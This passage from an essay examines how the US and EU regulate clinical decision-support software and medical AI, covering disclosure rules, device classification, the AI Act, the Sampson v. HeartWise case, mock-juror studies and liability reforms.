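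According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the repeal, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The EHR Association (2026), which represents electronic health record companies, was still studying the rule but expected several of the changes to benefit developers and health care providers.

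The essay accepts that few clinicians read the descriptions at the bedside but argues that clinicians were never the main readers. A hospital's safety and purchasing teams could use the descriptions to judge a tool before switching it on, and later to check whether it performs as the vendor promised. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the duty, and some made this argument. The argument is strong because researchers with hospital-wide data, rather than doctors on the ward, exposed the weakness of the first Epic Sepsis Model.

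Hospitals can still require the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system may get them, but a small clinic has less bargaining power. The FDA's review condition remains, so a developer that claims the exemption should still disclose its inputs, data and validation. But the developer itself judges whether it meets the condition, and from 28 December no federal certification rule will require this information in the record system.

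### The Snitem ruling on prescribing software

The European Union's approach began with a dispute over French certification. France required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. Philips France and Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, challenged the requirement. Philips sold a program for intensive care and anesthesia that already carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. EU countries may not put extra obstacles in the way of a medical device with that mark, so the case depended on whether prescribing software was a medical device.

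The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Snitem* on 7 December 2017 that a software function is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. The classification depends on the medical purpose the manufacturer intends, not on whether the software touches the body.

The court excluded software that only stores or transmits records, and software that only displays the contraindications in a drug's instructions. If a product has both medical and non-medical functions, only the modules with a medical purpose need the CE mark.

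A program that shows every doctor the printed warning for the drug Cytomel is not a device in the EU. If the program searches the patient's medication list, finds phendimetrazine and warns against the combination, that function is a device and may need a CE mark. The same alert may not need FDA review in the United States, where the FDA lists drug interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software, provided the doctor can review their basis.

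### How Europe classifies decision support

The *Snitem* judges applied an older directive, which the EU's Medical Device Regulation replaced in May 2021. The regulation classifies software by the harm that could result from the decisions it informs.

| Software | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs treatment or diagnosis, and the decisions could cause death or irreversible harm | III |
| Informs treatment or diagnosis, and the decisions could cause serious harm or lead to surgery | IIb |
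| Informs other treatment or diagnosis decisions | IIa |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
| Monitors other bodily processes | IIa |
| Other medical software | I |

Manufacturers can usually declare for themselves that class I software meets the requirements. An independent organization called a notified body has to assess software in class IIa or higher. A program that ranks blood pressure drugs would be at least class IIa because it informs treatment. Software that recommends vasopressor doses in septic shock might be class III because a bad dose could kill the patient.

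In Europe, disclosing the studies behind a ranking does not lower the software's class or take it outside the regulation. The FDA's chemotherapy and depression programs would both be devices there. Manufacturers must give users instructions that cover a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks, but they do not have to publish the formula.

Some software that has moved from class I under the old directive to a stricter class can stay on the market without a notified body's certificate until the end of 2028. The manufacturer must meet certain conditions and must not significantly change the software's design or purpose. A European doctor may therefore still use treatment software that no outside body has assessed.

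### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI in medical devices. A device that uses AI is high-risk under the Act if a notified body must assess it, as is the case for most software that recommends treatment. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which includes learned models but probably not a short list of hand-written penalties like the invented drug ranking.

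Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, the data it needs. Edwards could meet such a duty for the Hypotension Prediction Index by explaining what a score of 85 means and how often hypotension follows, without listing the 23 features. As in the United States, users get information for reviewing the score but not for recalculating it.

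The more specific duty of human oversight requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for signs of failure, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. The hospital must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who is not allowed to override a recommended infusion rate would not provide real oversight, even with a stop button on the screen.

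The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right applies to a separate list of uses, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, which does not include AI in medical devices as a general category. A patient whose doctor followed a learned ranking of blood pressure drugs would therefore not usually have this right, although the doctor would still have the ordinary duty to explain the treatment.

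None of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices applies yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply them from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Lawmakers were still negotiating that proposal in early 2026, so the binding date may have changed since then. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would apply only through later device rules.

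Some other duties already apply. Since February 2025, providers and organizations that use AI have had to take measures to ensure that their staff know enough about it. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to document the models' abilities and limits for developers who build on them. A firm that builds a prescribing assistant on such a model can use this documentation to choose and test the model, but that provision doesn't give the doctor who receives the advice a right to see the documentation.

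## Who is held responsible when software advice harms a patient

Regulators decide whether treatment software can go on sale, but they do not compensate the patients it harms. In the United States, a patient who wants compensation usually has to sue for negligence or product liability.

In a negligence claim, the patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and so caused the injury. Under product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took care. But most US states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was possible, as Mello and Guha (2024) explain in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*. Courts have also hesitated to apply product liability to software, because software is not a tangible object.

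### Sampson v. HeartWise: a "normal" report

Josh Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015 to have his heart checked. His father had died the previous December of a heart defect called right ventricular dysplasia, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned Isaac Health, the company that ran the clinic. Isaac Health used a screening program licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. The Alabama Supreme Court described what happened in its opinion of 26 May 2023, published by Justia as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*.

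The clinic's staff ran up to 31 tests, including blood pressure measurements, an electrocardiogram (EKG), blood tests and ultrasound scans. They sent the results to HeartWise's headquarters, where employees typed them into the company's proprietary software. The software compared the results with its protocols and labeled each result "normal" or "abnormal" in a report that no doctor at HeartWise reviewed. For a worried patient, a "normal" label amounts to advice that no further tests or treatment are needed, even though the program did not choose drugs.

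The software received only the measurements that the clinic's sonographer had taken from the heart ultrasound. Saylor testified that nobody interpreted the images themselves before Sampson died. The scan also covered only the left ventricle, although the father's disease was in the right.

The report labeled the ultrasound measurements normal, and Saylor had read the EKG himself and found it normal. In September a nurse practitioner told Sampson to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco, and, according to his mother, told him in effect that he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later. The autopsy attributed his death to an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition that thickens the heart muscle.

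### Why the claims against the doctors survived

Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued the doctors, the Isaac Health clinic, and HeartWise. The trial judge dismissed the whole case, but the Supreme Court revived the negligence claims against the doctors and the clinic on procedural grounds. The doctors had asked the trial judge to dismiss only the fraud allegations, so the judge should not have dismissed the negligence claims. Two of the nine justices would have let the dismissal stand because Alicia had not raised the mistake with the trial judge first.

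Mello and Guha write that the case could go to trial for a different reason, the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinized the software's result. Alicia did allege that the doctors had wrongly accepted the ultrasound as normal, but the justices did not rule on whether that was negligent, so the decision is not a precedent for a duty to double-check software. There appears to be no public record of a trial or settlement since.

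Joseph Salloum, a cardiologist who testified for Alicia, made the most damaging criticism of the clinic. He said that HeartWise had built its program for people in their fifties, and that putting Sampson and his mother through the same screening made no sense. He also considered the EKG too poor to interpret, although Alicia's other medical expert thought it could be read as normal.

Salloum could make these criticisms without access to the software. The doctors could not have recomputed the "normal" label, because the protocols were proprietary. But they could have looked at the images, and they could have seen from the list of tests that nobody had examined the right side of the heart.

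### Why the negligence claim against HeartWise failed

Alicia argued that HeartWise owed her husband a duty of care because a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure him. She relied on an earlier case in which a vending machine had electrocuted a child in a hotel and the court let the parents' claim against the distributor go to a jury. The justices accepted that a mistake could foreseeably hurt a patient, but found several problems with her claim.

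HeartWise's license required it to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report, while the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care." The justices concluded that HeartWise could have made only two relevant mistakes: entering data wrongly or using inaccurate protocols. Alicia alleged neither, instead accusing the company of failing to diagnose her husband and misreading his tests, which were the doctors' responsibilities.

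She also lacked evidence. Neither of her experts said the software should have flagged a problem, and Salloum said outright that he was not criticizing HeartWise. She argued on appeal that the company had designed the program badly, but her complaint had not alleged this. Finally, her allegations concerned medical care, and she had conceded that Alabama's medical liability law did not apply to HeartWise.

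*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that HeartWise escaped liability because its license left final decisions to doctors. That was only one of the reasons, and the same license would have left the company responsible for a faulty protocol. A family's lawyer would struggle to allege such a fault without seeing the protocols, and the court's opinion does not record whether Alicia's experts had seen them.

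The justices also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise based on its website, so the company might have to pay damages over its advertising, though not over its report. Alicia alleged that the company had falsely promised to detect serious health risks. Sampson's mother testified that the family had looked at the website together before booking, and the justices considered this enough for a jury to decide whether he had relied on it. One justice disagreed, pointing out that Sampson had written "Sister" in answer to a question on the clinic's form about how he had heard of the program. The court did not decide whether the claims on the website were false.

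### Why a bad result does not prove a defect

*Sampson* is one of 51 decisions that Mello and Guha analyzed after reviewing 803 cases. The decisions concern physical injuries involving AI or other software, and some have nothing to do with medicine. The medical cases fall into three groups:

- Software for managing care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, patients alleged that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not.
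- Software that doctors consult when making decisions, as in *Sampson* and the New Jersey weight-loss case.
- Software inside devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made an error while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a fatal dose of morphine.

Plaintiffs struggled when they could not identify a specific design defect. They had to show how and why the software gave a wrong answer, not just that it did, which is harder when its calculations are hidden.

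Suppose a program recommends twice the right volume of fluid because someone entered the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. If the formula is public, an expert can work backward to the wrong weight and ask why the program accepted it. The expert may never find the cause if the same recommendation comes from a learned model with a million fitted numbers. The developer can suggest that the hospital supplied bad data, and the family may be unable to disprove this.

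In a lawsuit against the doctor, it is hard to prove that the doctor should have known the advice was unreliable for that patient, because models work better for some groups of patients than for others.

Even a patient who finds the defect may lose because he cannot prove that it caused his injury. The error in SystmOne's translation table was specific and provable. Suppose it had hidden a man's smoking, his doctor had therefore not offered a statin, and he had then had a heart attack. If statins prevent a quarter of heart attacks, there is a 25% chance that the drug would have prevented his. Courts normally require a probability above 50%. If 100 such patients sued, all of them could lose, although the error had caused about 25 of their heart attacks. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of avoiding harm, which would help in these cases.

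Mello and Guha advise hospitals to address some of these problems in their contracts with developers. A contract can require the developer to disclose how it validated a model and to pay for errors in the output, while the hospital pays for misuse. The payment terms determine who covers the damages if a patient wins a lawsuit, but they do not make the patient's case easier to prove.

### Mock jurors and doctors who reject AI advice

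So few of these cases reach a verdict that researchers have tested potential jurors instead. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked roughly 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. In each scenario, a hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

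In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a new American sample. They also tested German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
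| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Doctors in the first and last rows gave the same standard dose, and their patients suffered the same harm. Yet the 2020 participants rated the doctor 5.77 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.55 if it had recommended something else. A conflicting AI recommendation can therefore make standard care look less reasonable.

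Rejecting standard advice lowered the American rating by 1.9 points in 2020 but only 0.7 points in 2023. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose in the 2023 study, the rating differed little whether the doctor accepted or rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, contrary to what some legal scholars had predicted.

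The experiments leave out much of what happens in a lawsuit. Participants read a short description and heard no expert witnesses. In a real case, a doctor who had followed a clear standard of care could win even if jurors would have preferred the AI's choice. The standard can also allow more than one dose, because the law may protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession.

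### When AI finds what the doctor missed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published a better-known experiment, on the reading of scans, in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits, one over a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed and the other over a missed lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

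*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports how often participants sided with the patient. In the brain bleed case, about 56% did so when AI was not mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% did so when the AI had flagged the cancer.

Fewer participants sided with the patient once they knew how often the AI was wrong. This makes sense, because jurors otherwise see only the case in which the AI was right. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only ten show a bleed. A radiologist who overrode every flag without looking at the scans would be right 90 times. That would be terrible practice, but it shows that disagreeing with an AI is not in itself evidence of carelessness.

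Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later study of 282 people. About 75% found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it twice. The radiologist missed the same bleed in both cases, so participants apparently gave credit for the extra effort.

These results do not transfer directly to treatment advice. A radiologist can look at a scan again to check whether it shows a bleed, but when a doctor rejects a recommended vasopressor dose, the doctor and the jury may never learn which dose was better. A lawyer could still show the jury that the software had advised something else, which is the situation in the chemotherapy experiment.

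Both sets of experiments suggest that doctors may protect themselves legally by agreeing with the software. That incentive is worrying because doctors already follow wrong advice too often in some tests. Bernstein worries that doctors might instead protect themselves by ordering extra scans and examinations, which would raise costs and make patients anxious.

### Doctors, developers, hospitals and patients

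Under the traditional view, the doctor makes the final decision and is responsible for it. HeartWise argued in court that its software was a tool like an X-ray, which the doctor chooses to use and then interprets. Many doctors expect courts to take this view. "Ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor," a psychiatrist says in the interview study *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says health care providers remain liable in most American states when they use an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

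The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, wants to change this. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*) that gives separate duties to doctors, AI developers and the organizations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues that doctors cannot be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when so much about the AI is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It says responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

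In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a product, the AMA wants that organization or the vendor to be held responsible for harmful errors. One of its examples is a plausible treatment recommendation that is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and that the doctor may be unable to verify.

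The AMA's case is strongest when use is compulsory, because the doctor neither chose the software nor was free to ignore it. The phrase "as intended" is more of a problem, because developers write the instructions, and a cautious developer will tell doctors to verify every recommendation. A doctor who trusted the software would then not have used it as intended, and would lose the protection in the very cases the AMA wants it to cover.

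Hospitals also want developers to take more responsibility, particularly for monitoring performance, because hospitals struggle to find flaws in software whose inner workings they cannot see. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for what the agents do. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's actual risk.

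Some developers already accept part of the liability. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance. Such coverage is easier to justify for a company whose software does much of the prescribing than for one whose software only displays a risk score, though an insurer would have good reason to examine either company's error rate.

Patients have the most to lose if these groups settle liability among themselves. In *Sampson*, HeartWise defeated the negligence claim partly by pointing to the doctors' responsibilities. If a state shielded doctors without creating a matching claim against developers, a family in a similar case might have nobody to sue. The AMA wants responsibility to move to developers and hospitals, but a legislature could shield doctors without making that change.

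Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare Delivery*, argue that the debate over responsibility focuses too much on doctors. They examined 12 American legal cases and 19 other reports of harm. Eleven of the legal cases involved AI that affected clinical decisions. Mansi and Riedl highlight insurers that use AI to deny claims. In those cases, the insurer may have overruled a doctor who recommended the right treatment. The sample is small and they do not present it as complete, so it cannot be used to estimate how common each kind of harm is.

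They want the law to recognize everyone who shapes an AI system's effect on a patient, and developers to design explanations that patients' lawyers can use. A lawyer would need a record of the inputs, the output and the software version on the day of the decision, while a doctor choosing a drug would have little use for the version number.

### The new European rules on proof

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive addresses the difficulty of proving a defect in complicated software. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. Manufacturers are liable for defects that cause death or injury even if they were not negligent.

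The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose a scoring program whose calculations are secret recommends a vasopressor dose several times larger than usual, and the patient suffers tissue damage. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the chart and an expert's opinion of the dose, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the program was defective.

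The manufacturer might instead hand over a million fitted numbers that no expert can interpret. Under a further rule, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption, for example by proving that the recommended dose was right for this patient and that a nurse set the pump incorrectly.

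A court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. This links compensation to device regulation, because a company that skipped a required safety measure would find it harder to defend itself.

In a case like *Sampson*, the directive would also prevent the manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, so a license that leaves final decisions to the doctor would not protect it from a patient's claim. Fault by someone else, such as the doctor, would not reduce its liability to the patient either. But the manufacturer would be liable only if its product was defective. If Salloum was right that HeartWise's program worked as designed and the clinic used it on the wrong person, the directive might not have helped Alicia.

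It might not help the man who missed a statin either. The drug had a 25% chance of preventing his heart attack, so he could hardly show that the fault was the likely cause. He could invoke another rule, under which a court presumes causation if the harm is typical of the proven defect, but the manufacturer would reply that three in four such heart attacks would have happened anyway.

As of early December 2026, patients cannot yet use these rules. EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that go on the market or into service after that date. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so software a hospital already uses could stay under them for years, although a substantially modified version may count as a new product. Patients may have to wait longer in countries that pass their laws late.

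The directive also does not change how patients prove that a doctor or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims easier when AI was involved, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Is it fair to blame someone who could not check?

Doctors who object to being blamed for software errors can appeal to the familiar moral principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. They can argue that it is unfair to hold a doctor responsible for errors in a calculation the doctor cannot repeat, because the doctor has no way to detect those errors and so cannot avoid them.

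The argument fails because a doctor who cannot repeat a calculation may still be able to detect an error in its result. Doctors did not need HeartWise's protocols to look at an ultrasound image. The secrecy of the formula does not excuse a doctor who could have judged the recommendation on medical grounds but failed to do so.

The principle fits the general practitioners who used QRISK2 in SystmOne much better, because the wrong scores they saw looked believable. They could have found the fault by typing the data in again, but blaming someone for omitting a check is fair only if they had a reason and a realistic chance to make it. By that standard, most of these doctors did nothing wrong.

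TPP, SystmOne's maker, may have been able to find the error, though, because it could have tested the translation table before releasing it. The moral principle excuses only people who could not have found an error. This is the best argument for the AMA's idea of matching responsibility to the ability to prevent harm.

One reply to the doctors is that medicine has always depended on things they cannot check. A doctor who prescribes a pill does not test its contents, and we do not blame the doctor if the factory filled it with the wrong drug. But we would blame a doctor who bought pills from an unknown website. Similarly, a doctor who chooses to rely on an untested program is responsible for that choice, even if the doctor could not have detected the error. If the hospital chose the program and required everyone to use it, the hospital bears most of that responsibility.

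Having a human approve each recommendation can hide this shift. Johns Hopkins University researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume that the operator controls the technology. But a doctor who has seconds to approve a dose and can't see which weight the software used has little chance of knowing when to reject it, even with the authority to do so.

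Exempting doctors from all liability for following software advice would go too far. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability affects what doctors, hospitals and developers do. With a full exemption, doctors would have one less reason to open the image or read the drug label, and in many hospitals no one else would do it.

Blame and compensation are also separate questions. A patient with damaged kidneys needs money for treatment whether or not anyone behaved badly. Under product liability law, a careful manufacturer may already have to pay, on the reasoning that it profits from the product and can spread the cost through its prices. New Zealand has a public scheme that compensates people for many treatment injuries without requiring them to prove fault. Such a scheme would spare families from having to find a defect in a program they cannot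 inspect. But it would also reduce the pressure that lawsuits put on developers, so someone would still have to investigate the software and make the company fix it.
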